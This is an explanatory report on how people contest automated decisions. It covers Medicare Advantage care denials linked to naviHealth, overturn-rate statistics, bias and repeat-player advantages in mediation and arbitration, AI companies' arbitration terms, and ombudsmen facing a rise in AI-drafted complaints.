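NaviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, handles requests for care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for skilled nursing in June 2024. NaviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14% of those, while insurers that did the work themselves denied 11% and other contractors 9%. Insurers later overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed.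 *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing denials. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, cited reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth uses AI to assess what care people need. That makes AI a plausible contributor, but the inspector general suggested that insurers might be training and supervising contractors badly.

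*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, uses company documents to show that UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. When the company tested one automated model in 2021, staff worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes of a company meeting, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, some of the increase came from more accurate decisions. The Senate staff considered the denial rates troubling whether software or people had caused them.

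The same investigation found that a UnitedHealth working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer with such a tool could help patients by reviewing the cases it expected to lose before denying them. It could also identify which patients it could deny with little risk of an appeal. The investigation did not establish that UnitedHealth did either.

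A lawsuit against UnitedHealth may eventually reveal more. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. They blame the cutoff on nH Predict, a naviHealth algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with about six million others. According to *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, by the lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026), the plaintiffs say the company's plan documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. A patient who believed that promise would have had little reason to ask about an algorithm. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et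 al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict in news of the case is the alleged overturn rate among patients who appealed, and that the plaintiffs themselves say only about 0.2% of patients did. If both figures are right, fewer than two patients in every thousand won a reversal. The figures are weak evidence of how often the algorithm was wrong about everyone else.

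### Why a high overturn rate is hard to interpret

Suppose the fraud model at the bank in the earlier example wrongly freezes the accounts of 1,000 customers, of whom 100 appeal and 80 win. The bank could truthfully announce that 80% of appeals succeed (the overturn rate), even though appeals helped only 80 of the 1,000 harmed customers, or 8%.

One explanation for a high overturn rate is that the appeals channel works well. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine appeals closely, which might explain why they overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. Insurers overturned 47% in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in the marketplaces for individual insurance, where KFF found no automatic outside review. But an insurer may also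 overturn denials to protect its public quality rating, which falls if the independent reviewer overrules it. It may therefore prefer to pay the few people who appeal and keep refusing the rest.

A high overturn rate can also mean that the first decisions were bad. The inspector general concluded from a 95% overturn rate in skilled nursing that insurers had refused some people care they needed. Or the doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal, in which case the insurer's first decision was reasonable given what it had, though the patient still had to wait.

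Finally, the people who appeal may have unusually strong cases. Suppose the bank froze 10,000 accounts, 9,000 because of real fraud, and none of the fraudsters appealed. The model would have been right about 90% of the accounts, and the overturn rate would still be 80%. If the bank had instead frozen only 1,100 accounts, 100 because of real fraud, the model would have been wrong about 91% of them, but the same 100 customers could have appealed and the same 80 could have won. The bank could not distinguish these two situations using the appeals alone.

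To tell them apart, someone has to check decisions that nobody appealed. The inspector general did this with a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Expert reviewers found that 13% were wrong, according to APTA (2022), the American physical therapists' association. If the overturn rate had applied to every denial, the figure would have been around 80%. Even so, if the error rate was still 13% in 2024, more than half a million of that year's 4.1 million denials would have been wrong.

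A better appeal channel can have a lower overturn rate. Suppose the bank again froze 10,000 accounts, but then added a simple appeal button to its app. This time, 600 customers whose accounts it froze wrongly appeal, along with 900 whose accounts it froze rightly. If staff reopen 480 of the wrongly frozen accounts and reject all the other appeals, the overturn rate falls from 80% to 32%, but the share of harmed customers who get help rises from 8% to 48%. The overturn rates that online platforms publish need the same caution.

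### Who complains less?

People who complain also tend to differ from people who don't. Useful evidence comes from American cities, where residents can report potholes, fallen trees and other problems to a service line, usually by calling 311. Research on these lines is not about AI, but it involves the same uncertainty, because a neighbourhood that sends in few reports may have few problems, or its residents may not be reporting them.

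*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to separate how often problems occur from how readily residents report them. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, and how quickly other people then report the same tree indicates the reporting rate. If reports arrive at an average rate of λ per day, the expected wait for the first one is 1/λ days. For example, if ten fallen trees attract 20 further reports over a combined 100 days, λ is 0.2, and a tree will lie there for five days on average before anyone reports it.

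The researchers applied a fuller version of this method, which accounted for how serious each problem was, to reports in New York and Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as fast as others. They estimated that a hazardous tree went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Damage to roots, sewers or sidewalks, which is harder to spot, went unreported for an estimated 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. In New York, areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported faster, while areas with more Black residents or an older population reported more slowly. In Chicago, areas with more Black residents also reported more slowly, but some of the other links differed.

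Other research on New York mostly agrees. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combined residents' reports with the city's own inspection ratings, and also found more reporting in richer, better educated and whiter areas. Contrary to the earlier finding, it found more reporting in older areas, so it is unclear whether older people are under-represented. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared complaints about heating and hot water from buildings in similar physical condition. Socioeconomic status, type of household and language proficiency all affected how much people complained, and some residents seemed to make little or no use of the line even when their heating failed. Like a frozen account, a cold flat is a problem that strangers cannot see and report, so heating complaints are a closer comparison than reports of fallen trees.

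These studies compare neighbourhoods, so they do not prove that a particular poor or Black resident is less likely to complain than her neighbour. The duplicate-report method also needs several people to come across the same problem independently, so it would not work for frozen accounts.

If the same inequalities affect complaints about AI, easier appeals will not necessarily reduce those inequalities. Felstiner and colleagues warned that reforms such as small claims courts and free legal help might widen inequality, because they further help people who have already turned a bad experience into a dispute. A faster appeal at the bank would mainly benefit the 100 customers who were going to appeal anyway. To help the other 900, the bank would have to look for them. New York's parks department was considering a similar proposal from Liu and colleagues, to send inspectors to areas that report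 few problems without waiting for residents to call.

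## Does informality put weaker parties at a disadvantage?

A customer who does complain usually doesn't get the hearing and cross-examination of a full trial. Much of the American debate about whether this harms weaker parties goes back to two articles that give quite different reasons for concern.

### Prejudice and the courtroom

Delgado, Dunn and colleagues argued in *Fairness and Formality* (1985) that alternative dispute resolution makes prejudice more likely to affect the result. They drew on social science research which found that many people hold prejudices, but the situation influences whether they act on them. A courtroom discourages people from doing so because the judge has a professional duty to be impartial, rules restrict what anyone may say, lawyers stand between the parties and the public can watch. In a private meeting with few rules, a prejudiced person has less reason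 to hold back, and the other person may press their claim less forcefully.

Delgado and colleagues, quoted in Bernard's *Minorities, Mediation, and Method* (2008), thought the danger was greatest when a member of a dominant group confronts an outsider directly over a personal matter, in a closed setting with few rules, and nothing makes clear that public values should prevail. An example is a white homeowner and a Hispanic neighbour meeting in a small room to discuss a broken fence. Delgado and colleagues wanted the riskiest kinds of case to go only to court, and safeguards added to informal procedures for the rest.

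A 1972 experiment, described in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996), offers some support for the idea that informality puts weaker parties at a disadvantage. Researchers gave male law students a test case with a list of lawful and unlawful considerations, and told them to use only the lawful ones. Even students who admitted a personal bias gave the unlawful factors less weight. So an explicit rule can restrain bias, at least among people training to be lawyers. The experiment did not test what happens in mediation.

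Bernard objects that Delgado and colleagues compared mediation with a kind of trial that poorer people rarely get. Most American small claims courts do not apply the rules of evidence, and most people there have no lawyer. The judge may decide after a few minutes, largely on the documents. Delgado and colleagues acknowledged that they had considered only the safeguards of a trial, although most lawsuits settle before reaching one.

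### The advantage of meeting the same dispute many times

The other argument is based on how often each side faces a dispute, and does not depend on prejudice. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, distinguished repeat players, who face the same kind of dispute many times, from one-shot players, who face it once. A bank that freezes thousands of accounts a year is a repeat player, and the savings club organiser is a one-shot player.

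Welsh (2010), in *What Is "(Im)partial Enough" in a World of Embedded Neutrals?*, lists the advantages that Galanter attributed to repeat players. They learn from each dispute and can use that to rewrite the next contract. They can afford specialist lawyers because they spread the cost over many cases. They get to know the people who run the courts or complaint schemes, and they can lobby for better rules. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) gives the example of a manufacturer that expects challenges to a particular part, so it can invest early in research for its defence and improve its legal strategy from one case to the next.

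Repeat players can also choose which cases to fight. Suppose three savings club organisers complain to the bank. One has perfect records and would probably win, so the bank pays her well to settle. She has little reason to refuse, because she needs the money for rent and may never have another dispute with a bank. The other two have gaps in their records, so the bank lets their cases go to a ruling. It wins both, and the published decisions now suggest that freezing savings clubs is reasonable. Each choice is sensible, but together they gradually make the rules favour the bank.

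Galanter thought repeat players had these advantages in court as well, so his argument alone does not show that informal channels are worse. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat play was important in litigation, and that it was still unclear whether the "haves" came out ahead in court.

### The Albuquerque small claims study

LaFree and Rack tested both arguments in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where more than a third of residents were Hispanic. They collected 323 cases that a judge decided and 280 that went to mediation, all filed between September 1990 and August 1991 in a court that heard claims of up to $5,000. Three judges, one African American, one Hispanic and one white, heard almost all the court cases. Volunteers with at least 40 hours of training ran the mediations, usually in pairs, and had instructions not to predict what a judge would do. A typical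 session lasted a little over an hour.

The researchers measured each result as the money awarded or agreed divided by the money claimed. If a woman claims $1,000 for a botched repair and gets $600, the ratio is 0.6. A high ratio is good for the claimant and bad for the respondent, the person she is claiming from. After leaving out cases with no monetary result, the researchers had 312 court cases and 154 mediated ones. They excluded a few more because someone's ethnicity was unclear.

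They then used regression, a statistical method for comparing similar cases, to control for nine other factors. Three described the dispute: the size of the claim, whether the respondent had filed a counterclaim, and whether the parties already knew each other. The other six, such as whether each side had a lawyer and whether the case was a debt collection, indicated who was a repeat player. The table gives the results for claimants. "Anglo" is the local word for non-Hispanic white people, and each gap is the difference from Anglo men with otherwise similar cases.

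| Claimants | Court: average ratio | Court: gap after controls | Mediation: average ratio | Mediation: gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 0.74 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Anglo women | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.69 | +0.03 |
| Minority women | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Minority men | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Without the controls, minority men recovered much less than Anglo men in both court and mediation. In court, the controls accounted for most of the difference, and none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 cents less per dollar claimed, a statistically significant gap. The gap for minority women was close to significant. Anglo women did well in mediation, and as respondents they paid somewhat less than Anglo men.

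The gap also depended on who mediated. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants received 72 cents per dollar claimed and minority claimants 37. With one Anglo and one minority mediator, the figures were 76 and 41. With two minority mediators, they were 61 and 50, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Minority women recovered only 6 cents per dollar with two female mediators, but that figure comes from six cases.

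LaFree and Rack suggested three reasons for the gaps: respondents conceded less to minority claimants, Anglo mediators treated those claimants' demands as more negotiable, and minority claimants were more interested in results other than money. Minority claimants dropped their claims nearly three times as often as Anglo claimants. In one case, a Hispanic man had witnesses to vandalism by his Anglo neighbours, who had already confessed to most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators nevertheless described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours work out what they wanted. This is the kind of behaviour Delgado and colleagues feared, since no rule obliged the mediators to start from the confession.

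The study's findings about repeat players were less expected. In court, claimants with a lawyer recovered 28 cents more per dollar than similar claimants without one. In mediation, the difference was only 4 cents and could easily have been chance. Businesses collecting debts did well in both settings. Overall, mediation seems to have reduced the advantages of experience but left more room for ethnicity to affect outcomes. But experienced claimants could also choose between court and mediation, and those with lawyers refused mediation more often. One lawyer who did mediate said she collected more by letting people tell her how much they could afford.

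### What the Albuquerque figures leave out

The researchers picked cases at random for an offer of mediation, but people could decline it, so those who mediated may have differed from those who went before a judge. About a quarter of the court cases had already been through a failed mediation, so the court results may also reflect unfairness in those sessions or unusually stubborn respondents.

LaFree and Rack had to leave out the mediations that ended without an agreement, about a third of the total. They also left out cases settled for something other than money, such as a repair. Minority claimants settled for such results twice as often as Anglo claimants and tended to be more satisfied with them, so the ratio misses some of what they gained. Using the ratio also means assuming that claimants ask for what they are owed. Someone who asks for twice that amount will end up with a lower ratio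 than someone who asks for the exact amount, even if the mediator is fair.

The sample probably left out many of the poorest people. The study excluded evictions, which made up about 40% of the court's civil cases. Another 23% of cases ended without a hearing, mostly because the respondent did not answer the claim. Only about a fifth reached the kind of hearing or mediation studied.

The study also provides only weak evidence that the gap for minority men is larger in mediation than in court. The gap was 0.20 in mediation and 0.08 in court, a difference of 0.12. A rough calculation from the study's standard errors gives that difference a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so it could be due to chance. LaFree and Rack themselves reported only limited support for the idea that informality increases disparities.

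Minorities also recovered less than Anglos in court, largely because they were less likely to have a lawyer or to be collecting a debt. The controls separate that disadvantage from direct bias, but a man who loses because he could not afford a lawyer is still disadvantaged, even if an Anglo man without a lawyer would have lost too.

An earlier report on the same project, *MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993), was more emphatic. It found that minority claimants consistently received less and minority respondents consistently paid more, with larger differences in mediation. The report divided the award by the claim after subtracting from both any debt the respondent had already admitted. If a man claims $1,000, the respondent admits owing $400 and the settlement is $700, dividing the settlement by the full claim gives 0.7. The earlier report's ratio would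 be 0.5, because the two sides were arguing over $600 and the claimant won $300 of it.

That measure is arguably closer to what the parties were fighting about. LaFree and Rack abandoned it because admitted debts were linked to repeat players and to mediation, the things they wanted to study, and because the simple ratio let them keep 43 more cases. When they tried the older measure, the gap for minority women in mediation became significant. But two cases involving professional debt collectors accounted for that change, which suggests that the results for small groups are fragile.

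### Later evidence on mediation

Bernard's study of Oklahoma City seems at first to contradict the Albuquerque results. Between 2000 and 2004, law students who mediated in small claims courts wrote a report on each case. Bernard, who ran the mediation programme, reviewed about 300 reports, about 125 of which involved a minority party, witness or mediator. The students had to say whether race, ethnicity or national origin played a discernible role, and in an estimated 90% of the cases involving minorities they said it did not. Bernard concluded that gender might matter more than race, and social class more than either.

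These reports cannot settle whether mediation is biased. They come from the mediators, who may not notice their own prejudices and knew that their professor would read what they wrote. The mediators who called the man in Albuquerque rigid might well have reported that ethnicity played no part. Bernard did not compare the amounts that different groups received, and does not claim statistical validity. But the Oklahoma programme supervised its mediators closely, asked the parties about bias and ended sessions that seemed likely to harm someone, so it may actually have been fairer.

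Bernard's cases are most useful for showing why a settlement figure can mislead. In one, a man refused a car dealer's offer to reduce his debt from $6,000 to $2,000. The mediator was baffled until she remembered that he planned to file for bankruptcy and believed he needed a $6,000 judgment to qualify. In another, a Black woman who worried that a garage was overcharging her rejected a plan to pay in instalments. The judge then ordered her to pay everything at once, and when she asked to go back to the mediator, it was too late.

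For a 2017 article, Gilat Bachar and Deborah Hensler searched for every study that tested whether mediation and arbitration produce biased results, and found 38 from three decades. Shack (2018), in *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*, reports that the studies gave mixed and contradictory answers and often lacked rigour. Bachar and Hensler thought the results tended to show women and minority men doing worse than white men in mediation, but they drew no firm conclusion.

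Delgado (2017), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Alternative Dispute Resolution*, wrote that large controlled studies had shown minorities, women and the poor doing better in court. Bachar and Hensler's review does not support so broad a claim, and neither does the Albuquerque study, since Anglo women did rather well in mediation there. Craver (2017), in *Do Alternative Dispute Resolution Procedures Disadvantage Women and Minorities?*, replied that stereotypes influence judges and jurors too, and that women and minorities who prepare well can negotiate good terms. But preparation is easier for people with time, education and advice. The evidence suggests that informality can let prejudice affect results, but nobody knows how often this happens or whether a typical small claims hearing is better.

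### Arbitration under a contract the other side wrote

A repeat player has an advantage in arbitration that it lacks in mediation, because it can write the procedure into its contract before any dispute begins. Welsh worries about "embedded neutrals", decision-makers who hold that role because of a special relationship with one party. In one case she cites, a farmer had to bring his dispute with a grain company before a trade association. The company belonged to the association, paid it more than $26,000 a year and had a senior employee on its board. A federal appeals court held that these ties would not prove bias. In another case, an accounting firm's employee had to argue before a panel of five of the firm's own partners.

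Research on employment arbitration has found a repeat-player effect. Lisa Bingham's 1997 and 1998 studies, which Welsh cites, found that employers who arbitrated repeatedly did better than employees, and that when they lost they paid less than employers who arbitrated only once. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) examined 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007 under procedures written by employers. Employees won 21.4% of the 1,213 cases that arbitrators decided after a hearing, and the median award to those who won was $36,500. Both figures were lower than those reported for employment trials.

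Colvin also found that employees won less often against employers with several cases, and less often when the same arbitrator had already appeared in another case with that employer. Galanter's argument could explain the first pattern without any misconduct, because large employers have better lawyers and may settle strong claims before a hearing. The second pattern is more troubling because an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the employer, who may choose an arbitrator again, but not the employee, who probably won't. Still, a pattern across many cases does not prove that any particular arbitrator was biased.

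Consumers have had similar results. In its *Arbitration Study* (2015), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, examined disputes about products such as credit cards and payday loans. Among cases that began in 2010 and 2011, arbitrators ruled on consumers' claims in 158 and awarded the consumer some relief in 32, or about 20%. They ruled on companies' claims in 244 and awarded the company some relief in 227, or 93%. These rates are not directly comparable, because a company that claims an unpaid debt usually has an easier case to prove than a customer who alleges mistreatment. Many other cases settled on unpublished terms.

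Low win rates in arbitration do not necessarily mean that people would do better in court. An employee's case usually reaches trial only after a lawyer has agreed to take it and a judge has declined to dismiss it, so the cases tried in court are likely to be stronger. Arbitration is also faster and cheaper. Those of Colvin's cases that were decided after a hearing took about a year on average, and the employer nearly always paid the arbitrator. For someone with a $5,000 claim that no lawyer will take, a one-in-five chance of winning may be better than no hearing.

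*The Lost Promise of Arbitration* (Cole, 2017) goes further and argues that modern arbitration may protect minorities better than litigation does. Arbitration has become more formal in response to its critics, so if formality restrains prejudice, as Delgado and colleagues believed, it should now be safer. Cole proposes requiring arbitrators to give written reasons and appointing a more diverse group of them. Both reforms seem worthwhile, but the argument remains largely untested. Bachar and Hensler found no research on racial bias in arbitration, though they did find recent evidence that women did worse than men. Arbitration's low cost also helps only people who use it, and almost none of those bound by arbitration clauses ever do.

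### Mass arbitration

Most arbitration clauses forbid class actions, in which one case decides the claims of many people. Lawyers used this against companies by signing up thousands of people with the same complaint and filing a separate arbitration demand for each. Under its own contract, the company had to pay a fee for every demand. In February 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. The American Arbitration Association was charging DoorDash $1,900 per claim, so the fees alone would have been about $9.5 million. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after facing about 75,000 demands over its Echo devices, which left customers free to sue.

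Mass arbitration gives people with a single claim some of the advantages of a repeat player, because the same lawyers see thousands of similar cases and can compare them. It also gives a company a reason to care about a fault that costs each person very little. But much of the pressure to settle comes from the arbitration fees rather than the merits of the claims, so a company may pay to settle weak ones. Mass arbitration also works only when a law firm can find the people affected, and few lawyers would know to look for savings club organisers.

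### The terms that AI companies set

Companies have since rewritten their contracts with mass arbitration in mind, and OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT users are an example. The December 2024 version required users outside Europe to try to settle a dispute informally for 60 days before starting a case. After that, most disputes went to binding arbitration, usually by video, although either side could use a small claims court. Users gave up class actions and jury trials. They could opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account, long before most would have a dispute.

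If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers made much the same claim within 90 days, the terms grouped them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Five thousand claims would have cost the company about 100 sets of fees instead of 5,000, removing most of the financial pressure. But 50 people in one batch could show an arbitrator that they had all met the same fault, which none of them could easily do alone.

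Some other AI companies' terms did not require arbitration in 2025. Anthropic's consumer terms sent disputes to the courts in San Francisco, and Google's general terms, which covered its Gemini chatbot, sent them to the courts of Santa Clara County. A court is public and can hear a class action, but a user in Ohio would find it expensive to sue in California over a lost subscription. Companies revise these terms often, so a user with a dispute needs to check which version applies.

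These contracts don't normally bind someone who never signed up. If a landlord uses a chatbot to screen applicants, a rejected applicant has probably not agreed to arbitrate with the company that built it. She can still sue the developer, if she has a legal claim at all, but she has no contractual route to a hearing. Her dispute is mainly with the landlord, whose application form may contain its own arbitration clause.

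### Complaints in writing

Most complaints about AI decisions are likely to reach a reviewer through a form or an email, without the face-to-face meeting that worried Delgado and colleagues. The reviewer may not know what the complainant looks like or how she speaks. Shack describes another article by Welsh, which cites research showing that people of lower status are more willing to speak up online than in person. The Hispanic man whom the mediators found rigid might have done better if he had uploaded the neighbours' confession.

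But a reviewer can still guess a lot from a name, an address or imperfect English, and savings club payments may even suggest where the family comes from. The other conditions that Delgado and colleagues described remain, because the review is private and often has few rules. Bernard notes that short court hearings favour people who can tell a logical story concisely, and a written complaint form with a small text box does much the same. The Albuquerque figures come from mediators who sat in a room with both sides, so they cannot show how these effects balance out in a written review.

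Galanter's argument carries over much more easily. The bank benefits from having handled hundreds of frozen accounts even if it never sees the customer. It knows which excuses its reviewers accept and how much previous customers settled for. The customer does not know whether £40 is a normal offer or an insultingly low one, and she cannot find out if earlier settlements were confidential. She may not even realise that her best evidence would be a list of the club's members with the date each was due to receive the money.

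Bernard thinks the most important thing weaker parties lack is knowledge of what the law protects and which documents would prove their case. Mediators in Oklahoma could not provide this knowledge because their rules forbade legal advice. Bernard therefore thinks that correcting a serious imbalance requires active help from a lawyer or judge, and that mediation should assist the judge, not replace one. For a written complaint, an outside reviewer with the power to demand the bank's records could correct some of the imbalance, because the reviewer could examine a risk score that the customer did not know existed.

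An adviser could help before the complaint reaches a reviewer. Galanter asked whether people without power could improve their position by acting together, and an advice charity lets them do this on a small scale. After helping fifty people with frozen accounts, its staff would know which documents persuade the bank and how much it usually pays. They might also notice a pattern in who was affected, such as eleven of the fifty running savings clubs.

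## What do ombudsmen and online dispute services achieve?

An ombudsman can make up for some of the knowledge and power that a customer with a frozen account lacks. The office has handled thousands of disputes with banks, can demand the bank's records and knows roughly how much compensation a day without money warrants. An online dispute service can make complaining easy enough that people do it over very small sums. How well either works depends a good deal on whether the other side has to take part.

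### A binding ombudsman and one that recommends

A decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service binds a bank if the customer accepts it. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which deals with English councils and care providers, can only recommend a remedy. A family that thought a council's software had placed it too low on the housing list would complain to this ombudsman. The table compares the two services for the year to March 2026, mainly using the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) and the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* (2026).

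| | Financial Ombudsman Service | Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| New complaints | 214,872, down 30% | 27,625, up 33% |
| Upheld | 30% of complaints | 86% of investigations, or 17% of all decisions |
| Speed | 46% resolved within three months and 77% within six, leaving out car-loan commission cases | About 35 days to a first assessment |
| Compliance | The customer can enforce an accepted decision in court | Authorities act on 99.9% of recommendations, sometimes late |

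The uphold rates differ so much partly because the offices count different things. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation "once-in-a-generation" chance to fix public services* (2026), the local government ombudsman decided 22,006 complaints, investigated 4,335 and upheld 3,707. Some complaints needed no investigation because the council had already dealt with them properly. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's *Statistics 2025-26* (2026) gives an uphold rate of 81%, but only 163 of the 6,075 complaints the office closed were fully investigated.

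The 30% uphold rate for financial complaints, from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026), also changes with the mix of cases. According to the service's quarterly figures (2026), the rate was 26% between April and June 2026 because staff closed a batch of car-loan complaints without upholding them. Excluding those cases, it would have been 30%. A customer with a frozen account cannot work out her own chances from any of these figures.

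Councils carry out 99.9% of the local government ombudsman's recommendations, although it cannot force them to. In more than 750 instances they acted later than they had agreed to, which matters if the remedy is support for a child at school. Councils answer to voters, and the ombudsman publishes decisions that name them. A software company that sells to councils has less to fear from a critical report, so the councils' record is weak evidence that an AI ombudsman could be effective without binding powers.

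Neither office is quick enough to help someone whose rent is due today, and queues elsewhere are worse. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman covers the National Health Service in England and government departments, so it may receive complaints about automated benefit decisions. It had 3,428 complaints waiting for a caseworker at the end of March 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). The ombudsman forecast in its budget request, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Main Estimates Memoranda for 2026-27* (2026), that the wait would grow to more than 12 months without action.

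Complainants pay nothing to use the Financial Ombudsman Service, but it spent an average of £1,175 on each case it resolved in 2025/26. That is almost thirty times the £40 that Kroo gave Mr H for his frozen account. For harms of that size, preventing the error would often be cheaper than adjudicating it.

Evidence on who uses these offices is patchy. The Financial Ombudsman Service recorded 25% of its users as vulnerable in 2025/26, up from 10% a year earlier, but it had trained staff to recognise vulnerability, so the rise may partly reflect better recording. Only 54% of the public recognised the service's name. People who arrange their own care make up about 23% of care users in England but bring disproportionately few complaints, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Ombudsman calls for reform of adult care complaints in annual review*. The Public Services Ombudsman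 for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes a marked increase in use by people from diverse ethnic backgrounds, so outreach may help.

### Investigating without waiting for a complaint

Some ombudsmen can investigate without a complaint, in what is called an own-initiative investigation. The office picks a suspected problem, puts the same questions to several organisations, compares their answers and recommends changes to all of them. In 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, looked at how 15 EU agencies handle staff who leave for private companies. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that seven had rules on conflicts of interest and four checked whether former staff followed the restrictions on their new work. After this comparison, which a complaint about one former official would not have produced,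 the ombudsman published guidelines for all the agencies.

The same method would suit the savings clubs. An investigator could ask ten banks how many accounts their fraud models froze last year, how many of those freezes were mistakes and what the wrongly frozen customers had in common. The Financial Ombudsman Service cannot do this, because Parliament set it up to resolve individual complaints. It can pass concerns to the regulator, and in 2025/26 it made 18 formal referrals about firms' conduct. A bill the government introduced in May 2026 would require the service to seek the regulator's view when an issue may affect consumers more widely. The bill would also require it to find that a firm acted fairly if the firm had followed the regulator's rules as intended, which could make it harder for a savings club organiser to win.

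Ombudsmen who can investigate without a complaint do not do so often. The Welsh office has closed 20 own-initiative investigations since a 2019 law allowed them, or about three a year. By comparison, it received 3,232 complaints about public services in 2024–25. The local government ombudsman in England has no general power to start its own investigations, though it can widen one if a complaint leads it to other people with the same problem. Ombudsmen do sometimes investigate automated decisions on their own initiative, as Australia's did with the Robodebt welfare scheme.

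An ombudsman can also ask an institution how it uses AI without anyone first having to prove harm. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission's use of AI* reports that the European Commission explained how it used AI to analyse public feedback, look for breaches of competition law and handle complaints. The ombudsman suggested training the officials who oversee these systems, encouraging them to depart from a system's suggestions in specific situations, and considering whether to tell people when AI had helped to write a reply. But the ombudsman relied on information from the Commission, and the suggestions do not show how often the systems were wrong.

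### Complaints about AI in finance

In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told a regulator's review that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although most British financial firms were using it. A count of complaints about AI will miss many that AI led to, because someone whose account is frozen complains about the freeze rather than the model. The low number may also mean that the systems cause little harm.

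The Service also pointed to a gap in its coverage, since customers who lose money by following advice from an unregulated AI tool cannot normally complain to the ombudsman. Someone who moves her savings into an unsuitable investment on the advice of a regulated adviser can ask the ombudsman to order compensation. If she followed the advice of a general-purpose chatbot instead, she has to find a legal claim to take to court or complain to the chatbot's developer, which will probably point to terms warning her not to rely on its answers. According to the Service, the charity Citizens Advice has already seen consumer problems of this kind.

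The gap exists because the ombudsman's powers cover only firms that carry on regulated business and pay for the scheme. Extending those powers to every chatbot that discusses savings would bring in companies that never set out to give financial advice. But people who cannot afford an adviser are probably the most likely to rely on a free chatbot, and they cannot take a complaint about it to the ombudsman.

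### What machine-assisted complaints do to capacity

The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before. It attributes part of the increase to AI tools that suggest the ombudsman to people looking for help with the EU administration. Inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492, so there were about 14 for every 100 complaints, compared with about 18 the year before. Some of the new complaints were evidently outside the office's remit, because it set up an AI task force partly to reduce such complaints.

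AI has mainly changed what people write to the Financial Ombudsman Service. From a small sample, the Service estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. AI made some of these replies clearer. Harris (2026), the Service's chief operating officer, writes in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI can help people with language barriers or neurodevelopmental conditions explain what happened. Other replies cited invented laws and past decisions, which caseworkers had to check. In the worst cases, professional representatives answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages.

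According to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*, South African firms also use AI to reply to complaints, so the country's financial ombudsman may have to read AI-written arguments from both sides.

An ombudsman's office can quickly be overwhelmed if complaints become slightly more numerous and slightly slower to handle. Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints a month and has just enough staff to close them. If complaints rise by 10% and each takes 10% longer, 1,100 will arrive each month and staff will close about 909. After a year the backlog will be nearly 2,300 cases, and a new complainant will wait about two and a half months before anyone looks at her case. Unless someone sorts the cases first, urgent ones will wait as long as hopeless ones.

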